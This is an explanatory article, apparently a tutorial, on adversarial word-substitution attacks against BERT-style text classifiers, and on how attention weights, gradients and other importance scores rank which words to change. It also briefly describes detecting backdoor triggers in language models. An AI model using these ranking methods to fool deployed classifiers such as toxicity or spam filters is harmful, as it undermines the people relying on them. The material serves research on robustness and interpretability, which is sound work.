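# Using self-attention weights to choose which part of a text to perturb in a classifier

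## Text classifiers, self-attention and adversarial examples

A text classifier assigns a piece of text to one of a fixed set of categories, such as spam or not spam. Many classifiers are transformers, neural networks that process a text by repeatedly averaging information across its words. Attention weights are numbers between 0 and 1 that set how much each word contributes to these averages. Because the weights seem to show which words matter, some researchers have used them to choose what to change in a text. They score each word or sentence by the attention it gets, change the highest-scoring one, and check whether the label changes. This method conflates three properties that a word can have separately: the model attends to it, it influences the prediction, and some acceptable replacement for it flips the label.

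*TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020), which presents a software library for attacking language models, gives an adversarial example using a film review. A classifier labels "Perfect performance by the actor" positive with 99% confidence. When "Spotless" replaces "Perfect", the same classifier labels the review negative with 100% confidence, although the meaning has not changed.

### From text to probabilities

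The classifier in that example is a version of BERT, a transformer that Devlin, Chang and colleagues at Google introduced in *BERT* (2018). BERT first splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a vocabulary of 30,000. The classifier then maps the sequence of tokens to one probability per category, and the probabilities add up to 1. The label is the category with the highest probability, so a change of wording can lower that probability a lot (from 0.99 to 0.60, for example) without changing the label.

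Classifiers of this type are still widely used. Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*, calls them the oldest and most established family of fast decision models and says they take 5 to 50 milliseconds per text. An experimenter can score and change a word, a phrase or a whole sentence, and "input element" here means any of these.

### Self-attention, step by step

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer for translation. The model first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers (768 in the smaller BERT) that also encodes the token's position. A self-attention layer then updates all the vectors at once.

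For every position, the layer multiplies the current vector by three learned matrices, which yields three new vectors: a query, a key and a value. To update the position of "performance", the layer takes the query from that position and computes its dot product with the key of every position in the text, its own included. It divides each product by $\sqrt{d_k}$, where $d_k$ is the length of the key vectors, and passes the results through a softmax, a function that turns any list of numbers into positive numbers adding up to 1. These are the attention weights. The output for "performance" is the average of all the value vectors, weighted accordingly. With the queries, keys and values of all positions stacked as the rows of matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$, the whole step is

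$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

Suppose a text has three tokens and the scaled products for one position are 2, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which sum to 11.11, so the weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The division by $\sqrt{d_k}$ is meant to help training. Dot products of vectors with many dimensions tend to be large, and Vaswani and colleagues suspected that large products push the softmax into a region where its gradients almost vanish. The weights depend only on queries and keys, so a position with a weight of 0.67 can still contribute little if its value vector is small.

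Each layer does this several times in parallel, with different learned matrices. Each parallel copy is called a "head", and the layer joins the heads' outputs and multiplies them by one more matrix. The smaller BERT has 12 layers of 12 heads, so it produces 144 tables of attention weights. For a text of 20 tokens, each table has 400 entries, for a total of 57,600 weights. No single weight is the attention score for the word "perfect", so a method that needs one score per word must choose how to combine them, such as by averaging over heads or multiplying the tables of successive layers.

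Two other features of the design make the attention weights harder to interpret. First, a residual connection adds the layer's input to the output of the attention step, so a position's old vector also passes forward without being reflected in the attention weights. A small network then processes each position separately, with its own residual connection. Second, each layer mixes information across positions. After one layer, the vector at the position of "actor" already contains information from the rest of the review, so a weight on that position in layer 8 applies to whatever the previous seven layers have put there. Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, give this mixing as one of their reasons for not treating attention weights as a measure of a word's relevance.

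BERT places a special classification token, which stands for no word, in front of every text, and this token takes part in self-attention like any other. After the last layer, the output layer computes the label from the final vector $C$ at that position alone, as $\mathrm{softmax}(CW^{\top})$, where $W$ is a learned matrix with one row per category. *MaxPoolBERT* (Behrendt et al., 2025) points out that this one vector has to carry all the necessary information from the entire input. In the last layer, therefore, only the classification token's own row of attention weights can affect the label. For the 20-token text, that is 240 of the 57,600 weights across all layers. The weights in earlier layers also affect the label, but only through the later layers.

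### Attention pooling

An older design uses attention much more simply. A recurrent network processes the tokens in order and carries a running state from each to the next; a bidirectional one makes a second pass from the end of the text to the start. Either way the network produces one hidden state $h_t$ per word, and the classifier needs a single vector. Attention pooling supplies it with one attention layer that averages the hidden states. In the version that Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, studied most closely, the formulas are

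$$\alpha=\mathrm{softmax}\big(v^{\top}\tanh(W_1h+W_2q)\big),\qquad h_\alpha=\sum_t\alpha_t h_t,\qquad \hat y=\sigma(\theta\cdot h_\alpha)$$

Here $v$, $W_1$, $W_2$ and $\theta$ are learned, $\sigma$ turns the result into probabilities, and $q$ represents a second text, such as a question about the first. A film review comes with no second text, so designers either make $q$ a learned vector or leave it out.

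This network has one attention weight per word, and the weighted average goes straight into the output layer, with no other heads or later layers. That makes it a favourable case for using attention weights to identify what a classifier relied on, but each hidden state still contains some information from the neighbouring words.

*A Structured Self-attentive Sentence Embedding* (2017) uses "self-attention" to mean a pooling layer on top of a recurrent network, and a reader who knows only transformers will misread the term. *Enhancing Sentence Embedding with Generalized Pooling* (2018) distinguishes "self-attention network" from "self-attention pooling". The difference matters because much of the early evidence on attention as an explanation comes from pooling. Bastings and Filippova observe that the debate mostly features simple bidirectional recurrent classifiers, and findings about those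 do not automatically hold for BERT.

### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately designed to make a model err. The idea comes from image recognition, where an attacker can alter pixels so slightly that nobody sees the difference. Text allows no such thing, since any changed word is visible. Definitions for text therefore appeal to meaning. Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, require that the altered text $X_{adv}$ get a different label from the original $X$ and that the two stay similar enough:

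$$F(X_{adv})\neq F(X)\quad\text{and}\quad \mathrm{Sim}(X_{adv},X)\geq\epsilon$$

$F$ is the classifier under attack, usually called the victim model, and $\epsilon$ is a threshold the attacker picks. The program TextFooler produced the "Spotless" review.

The *TextAttack* library builds every attack from four parts, and *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing* (Roth, Gao and colleagues, 2021) organises its survey of the field the same way. One part is the goal, which may be any wrong label or one particular wrong label (these are the same when there are only two categories). Another is the set of permitted changes. TextFooler replaces a word with one of its 50 nearest neighbours in a vector space where synonyms lie close together. Other attacks misspell, insert or delete words, take suggestions from a language model, or paraphrase.

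Constraints then rule out some of the resulting texts. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, illustrate these constraints with Shakespeare's "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?" Changing "summer's" to "winter's" violates a constraint on meaning, and changing "compare" to "compares" violates one on grammar. "Am I gonna compare thee" keeps the meaning but would make a reader suspicious. The last part, the search method, determines which changes the attack tries and in what order. An attack can use attention weights in this part to choose where to perturb the text.

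How strictly an attack enforces its constraints greatly affects its results. One of TextFooler's successes turned a "surprisingly romantic ride" into a "surprisingly sappy motorbike". Morris and colleagues asked people to rate, from 1 to 5, whether TextFooler's changes preserved meaning. The average was 3.28, below their proposed minimum of 4. When they tightened the similarity thresholds to match human judgement and added a grammar checker, the attack's success rate fell from over 80% to under 20%. Whether changing a word can flip the label therefore depends heavily on which replacements are allowed.

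### Why the search needs guidance

If a text has $W$ words and each has $T$ possible substitutes, then each word offers $T+1$ options, counting the option of leaving it alone. As Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020), in *Searching for a Search Method*, point out, the number of altered texts is

$$(T+1)^W-1$$

where the 1 removes the unaltered original. Three words with two substitutes each give 26 altered texts, which anyone could check. The film reviews in one of TextFooler's test sets average 20 words, and with 50 substitutes per word the count is $51^{20}-1$, or about $1.4\times10^{34}$. A computer that tested a billion of them per second would need some $4.5\times10^{17}$ years. Constraints shrink this search space, meaning the set of altered texts that an attack's replacements and constraints permit, but usually not to a size that anyone could search exhaustively.

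Most of that number comes from changing many words at once. Only 1,000 of the texts differ from the original in a single word, and 475,000 differ in exactly two. An attacker who already knew which single word to change would have just 50 texts to try. Attackers can therefore benefit from a word importance ranking, which sets the order in which to try the words before any replacement begins.

Without a ranking, a greedy search tries every substitute for every word, keeps the best change, and repeats. For a text of $W$ words with $T$ substitutes each, the number of model runs grows with $W^2T$. If the search ranks the words first, it goes through them only once, and the number of runs grows with $WT$. Yoo and colleagues compared the two approaches in attacks on BERT using Yelp reviews and the strictest of their three search spaces. The full greedy search flipped 39.5% of the labels and ran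 the model 810 times per successful attack. A search that ranked words by the effect of deleting them flipped 33.7% and took 189 runs per success, about three quarters fewer.

### What the attacker can see

In a white-box setting, the attacker has the victim model's parameters and can compute its gradients, which show how the output responds to small changes in the input. In a black-box setting, the attacker can only submit texts and observe outputs. Xu, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text*, consider the black-box setting more practical because companies often keep their models' parameters private. A black-box model may return probabilities or only a label. Liang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *PivotAttack*, describe the label-only case as the most restrictive and realistic.

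Reading a victim model's attention weights requires white-box access because they are internal to the model. An attacker with this access can normally compute gradients as well. Without it, the attacker has to use attention scores from a separate surrogate model in place of the victim's.

### Measuring an attack

Researchers mostly report three figures. The attack success rate is the share of attacked texts whose label the attack changes; attacks normally start from texts that the victim model classifies correctly. The perturbation rate is the percentage of words changed, which is 20% for the "Spotless" review (one word in five). The query count is the average number of times the attack runs the victim model on a candidate text. (These queries are unrelated to the query vectors inside an attention layer.) Researchers still use these measures. *OASIS* (2026) reports success and perturbation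 rates for victims that range from a small recurrent network to the language model Qwen2.5, and Liang and colleagues compare attacks under a fixed limit of 100 queries per text.

TextFooler's results against BERT show how adversarial examples affect a text classifier that uses self-attention. The success rates below are calculated from the accuracies Jin and colleagues report for BERT before and after the attack.

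| Texts | Average length (words) | Success rate | Perturbation rate | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short film reviews | 20 | 87% | 16.7% | 166 |
| News items | 43 | 87% | 22.0% | 357 |
| Long film reviews | 215 | 85% | 6.1% | 1,134 |
| Articles, real and fake | 885 | 80% | 11.7% | 4,403 |

A perturbation rate of 16.7% means changing more than three words in a 20-word review, and a rate of 6.1% means changing about thirteen words in a long one. The example in which replacing "Perfect" with "Spotless" flips the prediction is therefore unusually easy, and a method that changes only the top-scoring word will probably succeed less often than these success rates suggest.

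Success rates from different papers are also hard to compare, because looser constraints on how an attack may alter a text allow more texts that fool the model. TextFooler's published success rate was higher than that of an earlier attack that used a genetic algorithm to recombine altered texts. When Morris and colleagues ran both search methods under the same constraints, the genetic algorithm succeeded more often.

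## What makes one part of a text influential

A word importance ranking gives each word a score, usually an estimate of its influence, meaning how much the classifier's output changes when someone removes or alters the word. This definition leaves open how to measure the output, what to put in the word's place, and whether to change other words at the same time. These choices can change the ranking. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, cite a comparison of six scoring methods on four tasks. The median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5 (1 means identical rankings).

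### Removing a word

Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, erased one word at a time and recorded the relative change in the log-likelihood of the correct label. TextFooler uses a plain difference in probability. If $F_Y(X)$ is the probability of the predicted label $Y$ for the text $X$, and $X_{\setminus i}$ is the text without element $i$, the deletion score is

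$$D_i=F_Y(X)-F_Y(X_{\setminus i})$$

If deleting a word changes the label, Jin and colleagues add the rise in the new label's probability to the word's score. With two categories, this rise equals the fall in the old label's probability, so the score doubles. They then drop very common words such as "the" and "when" from the ranking, since replacing them tends to break the grammar.

A variant keeps the word's position but fills it with a placeholder for an unknown word:

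$$M_i=F_Y(X)-F_Y(X_{i\to\text{unknown}})$$

Deletion and replacement both need only the model's probabilities, and both take one run for the original text plus one per element, or 21 runs for a 20-word review. The two methods can give quite different results. In *Robust Infidelity*, Crothers, Viktor and Japkowicz (2023) describe a classifier that rates the review excerpt "The beautiful images and solemn words" 99.1% positive. Deleting "beautiful", "images" and "solemn" lowers this to 88.0%, while replacing the same three words with placeholders lowers it to 71.7%.

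Scores can also be negative. One negative review in Li and colleagues' data recommends low expectations as "the best way" to get some pleasure out of the film. Erasing "best" made their model more confident in the correct label. An attacker should not perturb such a word, because it already pushes the model towards the wrong answer.

Probabilities and log-likelihoods rank the words within a text in the same order of influence, but can rank words from different texts differently. A fall in probability from 0.99 to 0.90 multiplies the negative log-likelihood by more than ten, while an equal fall from 0.60 to 0.51 raises it by about a third.

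### Gradients

An attacker with white-box access can avoid these repeated runs. The gradient score is the size of the gradient of the loss $L$ with respect to the word's embedding $e_i$, the vector that represents the word at the model's input:

$$G_i=\left\lVert\frac{\partial L}{\partial e_i}\right\rVert$$

If the model splits a word into several tokens, Yoo and colleagues average over them. One forward pass and one backward pass give the scores for all the words, however long the text is.

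*TextShield* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), a defence against word replacement, uses the gradient of the predicted probability instead. With the usual loss, $-\log F_Y$, the norms of the two gradients differ only by the factor $1/F_Y$, which is the same for every word in the text, so they rank the words in the same order. Shen and colleagues also derive that an attack that follows the gradient moves a word's embedding further when this gradient is larger.

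The weakness of the gradient score is that it describes very small changes. Replacing a word moves its embedding from $e_i$ to some other vector $e'$, and to a first approximation the probability changes by

$$F_Y(X')-F_Y(X)\approx(e'-e_i)\cdot\frac{\partial F_Y}{\partial e_i}$$

The effect of replacing a word depends on the direction of the move in embedding space as well as its length. The gradient norm corresponds to the most damaging direction, and there may be no synonym in that direction. The nearest real word may also be too far away for the linear approximation to hold.

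### Removing a word and replacing it

Most attacks put another word in the place of the one they take out. For targeting, therefore, the quantity that matters is the largest fall that any permitted replacement can cause:

$$R_i=\max_{w\in\mathcal{L}_i}\big[F_Y(X)-F_Y(X_{i\to w})\big]$$

where $\mathcal{L}_i$ is the set of permitted replacements for element $i$. This replacement effect can differ greatly from the removal effect $D_i$. Take an invented review that contains the words "superb" and "film", with P(positive) = 0.95:

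| Word | Fall when deleted | Fall with the best synonym |
|---|---|---|
| superb | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| film | 0.01 | 0.35 |

The deletion score ranks "superb" first, but every permitted synonym of "superb" is also strong praise, so replacing it barely changes the probability. "Film" carries little evidence of its own, but one of its synonyms is common in negative reviews, and substituting it lowers the probability to 0.60.

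The replacement effect is the fall from removing the old word plus the further change from putting in the new one. For "film" this is 0.01 + 0.34 = 0.35, and for "superb" it is 0.07 − 0.05 = 0.02. The further change depends on the new word, so no score computed from the original text alone, including an attention weight, can include it.

Cases like "film" also occur in real attacks. In *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency*, Ren, Deng and colleagues (2019) changed "nuclear" to "atomic" in a news item about South Korea. The classifier's label changed from science and technology (74% confidence) to world news (87%). In other cases, removing a word has the same effect as replacing it. Crothers and colleagues give the example of a news item about a "recall vote" in Venezuela. The classifier's label changes from world news to business whether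 "vote" is replaced with "election" or with a placeholder.

Hsieh, Yeh and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluations and Methods for Explanation through Robustness Analysis*, go further and define importance without any removal. For a set $S$ of input features, they look for the smallest change, confined to $S$, that alters the label:

$$\epsilon^*_S=\min_\delta\lVert\delta\rVert\quad\text{such that}\quad f(x+\delta)\neq f(x),\ \ \delta=0\text{ outside }S$$

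A set of features is important if a small change to it can alter the classifier's prediction, and if altering the prediction through the remaining features takes a large change. One objection to measuring importance by removing features is that it favours features whose values are far from the value that represents absence. If black stands for a missing pixel, a black dog in a photograph will seem unimportant. Finding the exact minimum change is intractable for neural networks, so researchers estimate it with an adversarial attack. A failed attack does not prove that changing a feature cannot alter the prediction. For a single word with 50 permitted synonyms, running the classifier on each one gives an exact answer.

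The ranking rule of Ren and colleagues, called PWWS for "probability weighted word saliency", combines removal and replacement. It first computes the masking score $M_i$ of every word. It then tries every permitted synonym of every word in the original text, and records the best one and its effect $R_i$. The priority of a word is

$$H_i=\mathrm{softmax}(M)_i\cdot R_i$$

The attack makes the recorded replacements in descending order of $H_i$ until the label changes. In the invented review, if masking has the same effect as deletion and the softmax covers only these two words, the weights are 0.515 for "superb" and 0.485 for "film". The priorities are then 0.010 and 0.170, so "film" comes first. (Including the other words would shrink both weights by the same factor.)

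The weights are so close because a softmax barely separates numbers that differ by a few hundredths. They matter much only when masking scores are far apart, so in most texts PWWS orders words largely by their replacement effect. In the most favourable of six comparisons, PWWS replaced 3.8% of the words in long film reviews. When Ren and colleagues chose the same synonyms but ordered the words by masking score alone, 14.4% were replaced.

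### Words that back each other up

All the scores so far come from changing one word at a time, which fails when two words give the classifier the same evidence. Suppose another invented review contains both "great" and "superb", again with P(positive) = 0.95. Deleting only "great" lowers the probability to 0.92, and deleting only "superb" lowers it to 0.91, so both words look unimportant. Deleting both lowers it to 0.30 and flips the label. Either word is enough to keep the review positive, but a ranking based on single deletions may put both below some word that matters less.

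One remedy is to search for sets of words directly. Li and colleagues trained a model by reinforcement learning to find the smallest set of words whose removal changes the label. Another approach removes one word, recomputes all the scores, and repeats. Once "great" is removed, the deletion score of "superb" rises from 0.04 to 0.62. Testing every pair in a 20-word text takes 190 runs, and testing every set of three takes another 1,140.

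*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which samples these combinations instead. LIME makes many copies of the text with random subsets of the words removed, runs the classifier on each copy, and gives more weight to copies that resemble the original. It then fits a simple linear model that predicts the classifier's probability from which words are present, and uses the model's coefficients as the scores. LIME doesn't need access to the classifier's parameters, but it needs many runs. One of the paper's timing examples uses 5,000 copies.

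LIME can also reveal influential words that readers would be unlikely to guess. Ribeiro and colleagues applied it to a classifier that separated messages about Christianity from those about atheism with 94% accuracy. "Posting", a word from the message header, was among the most influential words in one message. It appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism.

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among players. When words are added to an empty text one by one, each word changes the probability by an amount that can depend on the order. The Shapley value of a word is its average change over all possible orders. If the rest of the invented review stays fixed, "great" adds 0.61 when it is added before "superb" and 0.03 when it is added after, so its value is 0.32. The value of "superb" is 0.33. The two values add up to 0.65,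 the whole difference between 0.95 and 0.30, whereas the two deletion scores add up to only 0.07. As Sarpong and Commey point out, removing a word from the full text measures just one of the many contributions that a Shapley value averages.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proved that Shapley values are the only additive scores with three properties. The scores add up to the prediction, an absent word gets zero, and a word's score never falls when a change to the model makes the word contribute more. Calculating them exactly requires running the model on every subset of the words, so they also proposed Kernel SHAP, which uses a regression like LIME's to estimate the values from a sample of subsets.

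For a 20-word text, the costs of scoring every word compare as follows:

| Score | Access needed | Runs of the victim model |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion or masking | Probabilities | 21 |
| Gradient | Parameters | 1, plus a backward pass |
| Replacement effect, 50 synonyms per word | Probabilities | 1,001 |
| PWWS, 50 synonyms per word | Probabilities | 1,021 |
| LIME | Probabilities | Adjustable, often thousands |
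| Exact Shapley values | Probabilities | 1,048,576 |

An attacker can't tell even from an exact Shapley value whether two words work independently. Values of 0.32 and 0.33 could equally belong to two words that do, in which case changing either one would do considerable damage. Searching over sets of words avoids this problem. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, gave several methods the same number of passes through the model, typically 1,000, to find the tokens whose removal most reduces confidence. On a set of yes/no questions about passages, removing the tokens LIME chose lowered BERT's confidence by 52 percentage points on average. A local search, which starts from random sets and keeps any change that improves them, found sets that lowered it by 73 points.

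### The objection that deletion breaks the text

Deleting "film" from "a superb film" leaves "a superb", which no reviewer would write. The classifier's training data probably contained little like it. The fall in probability might therefore come from the broken grammar rather than from the loss of the information in "film".

Hase and colleagues reply that the cause is clear for a single trained model, because replacing part of the input changed the prediction. A classifier trained on damaged sentences might have reacted differently, but it would be a different classifier. They add that a word can be called important only in comparison with another input that lacks it. Sarpong and Commey illustrate this with the function $f=x_1x_2$, evaluated where both inputs equal 1. Each input gets half the credit when the baseline is (0, 0), but the second gets all of it when the baseline is (1, 0). Both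 answers are correct, so anyone who reports an influence score has to state the baseline, such as a gap or a placeholder.

A stated baseline can still be a poor one, and Hase and colleagues themselves think the objection points to a real problem. They imagine a BERT classifier trained to label single words as positive or negative. Masking the only word leaves just the placeholder, which never occurred in that training. The word's importance score then depends on the classifier's output for the placeholder, which the training data did not determine and which may reflect little more than the random numbers training started from. People who read an importance score expect it to reflect what the model has learned.

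Their experiments suggest that the effect is large. They removed random tokens in five ways and measured how much accuracy BERT and a related model, RoBERTa, retained with each. The models retained the most accuracy when the researchers inserted a mask token or blocked every position from attending to the removed token. Cutting tokens out of the text, as the deletion score does, lowered RoBERTa's accuracy on film reviews by up to 4.7 points more than blocking attention did.

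They then trained new classifiers on a mixture of complete texts and texts with most tokens removed. Ordinary accuracy fell by only 0.7 points on average, but the new models handled missing tokens far better. The apparent importance of words also shrank. On the yes/no questions, removing the most damaging tokens found by a random search lowered confidence by 56 points in the ordinary models and by 32 points in the new ones. Much of the original effect therefore seems to have come from unfamiliar input.

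Some later work makes such training a requirement. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) proposes classifiers that support masking, so masked text is not unusual input for them. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) includes the requirement in its definition of faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation reflects what the model used. Scores must predict the effects of a stated family of changes, and the model's training must have covered those changes. By this standard, deletion scores for an ordinary classifier are not faithful. They can still be useful to an attacker whenever they lead to a replacement that works.

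The problem is most serious when researchers use masking to compare classifiers. Crothers and colleagues tested BERT and RoBERTa on four datasets. They ranked the tokens of each text by integrated gradients, a method that averages the gradient along a path from an empty baseline to the real input. They then replaced tokens with placeholders, most important first, until the label changed. If this took $C_k$ of the $n_k$ tokens in text $k$, the fidelity of the classifier over $K$ texts is

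$$\text{Fidelity}=1-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{C_k}{n_k}$$

Some researchers have taken high fidelity to mean that a classifier is easier to interpret. On a dataset of Wikipedia comments, some of them toxic, BERT and RoBERTa were almost equally accurate, with F1 scores (which combine precision and recall) of 90.3 and 90.7, but BERT's fidelity was 30.4% and RoBERTa's was 11.8%. RoBERTa kept its original label throughout the masking in 86% of the texts, compared with 9% for BERT.

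The dataset accounts for part of this. About 91% of the comments are harmless, and removing words from a harmless comment rarely makes it toxic. A classifier that keeps its label is then correct, but the fidelity measure penalises it for being robust. Heavily masked texts also produce internal vectors unlike those of normal texts, so each classifier's response to them is hard to predict. In the "solemn words" example, the positive probability fell to 71.7% after three placeholders but rose again to 94.8% after five. Crothers and colleagues still consider masking useful for comparing explanations of the same classifier, but advise against using it to decide which of two classifiers is easier to interpret.

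## Turning attention weights into one score per word

Collecting attention weights takes almost no extra computation because the classifier already computes them whenever it processes a text. A single run supplies them all, so the experimenter doesn't need to delete words or sample subsets of the text. But even a short text yields thousands of weights, and different ways of combining them rank different words highest.

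### Weights from pooling layers

A classifier with attention pooling has one weight per word, which can serve directly as the word's attention score. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2016), in *Hierarchical Attention Networks for Document Classification*, extended this design to longer documents by pooling twice. Their network runs a bidirectional recurrent network over each sentence, which yields a hidden state $h_{it}$ for word $t$ of sentence $i$, and then computes

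$$u_{it}=\tanh(W_wh_{it}+b_w),\qquad \alpha_{it}=\frac{\exp(u_{it}^{\top}u_w)}{\sum_{t'}\exp(u_{it'}^{\top}u_w)},\qquad s_i=\sum_t\alpha_{it}h_{it}$$

The learned vector $u_w$ acts as a fixed query for informative words, so a word gets a larger weight the better its $u_{it}$ matches $u_w$. The network then repeats the procedure for sentences. Another recurrent network processes the sentence vectors $s_i$, and another attention layer, with its own learned vector, gives sentence $i$ a weight $\alpha_i$.

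The word weights add up to 1 within each sentence, so they can't rank words from different sentences. The only word in a one-word sentence gets a weight of 1, however uninformative it is. Multiplying each word's weight $\alpha_{it}$ by its sentence's weight $\alpha_i$ solves this, and the products add up to 1 over the whole document. Yang and colleagues instead used $\sqrt{\alpha_i}\,\alpha_{it}$ for their illustrations, which keeps important words in unimportant sentences visible. The two formulas can rank words differently. Suppose one word has a weight of 0.4 in a sentence with weight 0.5, and another has a weight of 0.9 in a sentence with weight 0.1. The first word ranks higher by the product (0.20 against 0.09), but the second ranks slightly higher with the square root (0.285 against 0.283).

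These weights depend on context. The weight of "good" was mostly low in one-star Yelp reviews and rose with the rating, while the weight of "bad" fell. Replacing both attention layers with plain averages lowered accuracy by only 0.6 to 1.6 percentage points across the six datasets.

### Rows, columns and averages

For a transformer, let $A^{(\ell,h)}_{ij}$ be the weight that position $i$ gives position $j$ in head $h$ of layer $\ell$. Averaging the $H$ heads of a layer gives one matrix $\bar A^{(\ell)}$, and each of its rows adds up to 1. Take a toy transformer with two layers and the text "good film", which has three tokens once the classification token stands in front. Its layer 1 weights, averaged over heads, are as follows (a softmax never produces an exact 0, so the zeros stand for tiny weights):

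| Position that layer 1 updates | Weight on classification token | Weight on "good" | Weight on "film" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification token | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| good | 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| film | 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

In layer 2, the classification token gives weights of 0.2 to itself, 0.3 to "good" and 0.5 to "film".

Perhaps the most natural attention score is the classification token's row in the last layer. If $c$ is that token's position and $L$ the number of layers, the score of token $j$ is

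$$s_j=\bar A^{(L)}_{cj}=\frac1H\sum_{h=1}^{H}A^{(L,h)}_{cj}$$

The rationale is that no other row in the last layer can affect the label. By this score "film" comes first, with 0.5.

A column sum instead measures how much attention a token receives from every position:

$$s_j=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bar A_{ij}$$

Summing the attention each token receives from all tokens also counts words that affect the label indirectly, by changing the vectors of other words. In layer 1 of the toy example, "good" receives 2.2, "film" 0.6 and the classification token 0.2. The sums add up to the number of tokens $n$, so the average is 1.

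An experimenter who doesn't know which layers or heads matter can average all of them before taking a row or a column:

$$\bar A=\frac{1}{LH}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\sum_{h=1}^{H}A^{(\ell,h)}$$

Das, Chen and Bhuyan (2025), in *Unmasking Backdoors*, used column sums of this matrix to find triggers, which are rare strings such as "cf" that an attacker has trained a model to answer with a chosen label. They expected a trigger to dominate attention in many heads, so they had no reason to select particular ones. They also expected it to dominate the gradients, and their final score multiplies the attention a token receives above the text's average by the size of its gradient relative to the average gradient. An ordinary influential word may receive high attention in only a few heads, and averaging across all heads can then make it hard to detect.

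### Attention rollout

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed a score that traces attention back through all the layers to the input. They start from the residual connection. If $V_\ell$ holds the vectors that enter a layer, then the attention step with its residual connection gives roughly

$$V_{\ell+1}=V_\ell+\bar A^{(\ell)}V_\ell=(\bar A^{(\ell)}+I)V_\ell$$

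where $I$ is the identity matrix. The rows of $\bar A^{(\ell)}+I$ add up to 2, so they halve it, and then multiply the results for successive layers:

$$\hat A^{(\ell)}=\tfrac12\bar A^{(\ell)}+\tfrac12I,\qquad R=\hat A^{(L)}\hat A^{(L-1)}\cdots\hat A^{(1)},\qquad s_j=R_{cj}$$

For the toy example, averaging layer 1 with the identity gives the rows (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), (0, 0.9, 0.1) and (0, 0.4, 0.6). The classification token's row in layer 2 becomes (0.6, 0.15, 0.25). Multiplying this row by the layer 1 matrix gives

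$$\begin{aligned}
\text{classification token: }&0.6\times0.6+0.15\times0+0.25\times0=0.36\\
\text{good: }&0.6\times0.3+0.15\times0.9+0.25\times0.4=0.415\\
\text{film: }&0.6\times0.1+0.15\times0.1+0.25\times0.6=0.225
\end{aligned}$$

"Good" now ranks first. Each term in a word's sum is the weight of one path from the classification token's final position back to that word in the input. The last term for "good", 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.1, is for the path through the position of "film". After layer 1, that position already contains some information from "good", so part of the attention that layer 2 seems to give to "film" belongs to "good".

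The later layer's matrix has to be on the left in the product, because putting layer 1 on the left would describe a text that passes through the layers in reverse order.

Abnar and Zuidema also proposed attention flow, which treats the entries of $\hat A^{(\ell)}$ as the capacities of pipes. A word's score is the largest flow that can pass between it and the classification token. A path carries only as much as its narrowest pipe, so with two layers the score of "good" is 0.3 + 0.15 + 0.25 = 0.70, and that of "film" is 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.25 = 0.45. Attention flow is much slower to compute because its running time grows with $n^4$ instead of $n^2$.

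Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout and flow on a small six-layer transformer that predicted whether the next verb would be singular or plural. In the last layer, the rank correlation with masking scores was 0.71 for rollout, 0.70 for flow and 0.29 for the raw weights. Rollout had almost no advantage on a sentiment classifier, where its correlation with gradient scores was 0.13, compared with 0.09 for the raw weights, in a sample of 100 texts.

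*Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) stresses that rollout uses only attention matrices, so it describes how attention passes information along, not how the hidden states change. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) points out that rollout estimates a token's contribution to the classification token's vector regardless of which class scores highest. An attacker therefore can't tell from a high rollout score whether a word supports or opposes the current label, and changing a word that opposes the label is likely to strengthen the prediction.

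### Attention multiplied by its gradient

Barkan, Hauon and colleagues (2021), in *Grad-SAM*, brought the label in. Let $z$ be the classifier's score for the class in question before the softmax. Their attention score is

$$s_j=\frac{1}{LHn}\sum_{\ell,h,i}A^{(\ell,h)}_{ij}\cdot\max\!\left(0,\ \frac{\partial z}{\partial A^{(\ell,h)}_{ij}}\right)$$

A token scores highly only if it receives a lot of attention and more attention to it would raise $z$. To first order, a weight times its gradient is how much $z$ would fall if that weight alone were set to zero.

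The formula discards negative gradients because BERT produces many near-zero weights with negative gradients. Suppose a word receives one weight of 0.4 with a gradient of 0.5, and twenty weights of 0.01 with gradients of −2. The large weight contributes 0.2 and the small ones together contribute −0.4, so a plain sum would be −0.2, wrongly suggesting that the word counts against the class. On long film reviews, Barkan and colleagues kept the top-scoring 30% of tokens and masked the rest. The classifier's F1 score was 0.949 with Grad-SAM, close to the 0.957 for complete texts. It fell to 0.743 when they kept the negative gradients, below the 0.837 for attention weights alone.

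A method's name doesn't fully determine its formula. For example, *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)* (Tuck and Verma, 2025) ranks words to detect adversarial texts. Its version of Grad-SAM keeps the negative gradients, and its rollout formula, as printed, puts layer 1 on the left and uses column sums instead of the classification token's row. Reproducing an attention-based ranking therefore requires the exact formula, including how it treats heads, layers and special tokens.

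### From subwords to words

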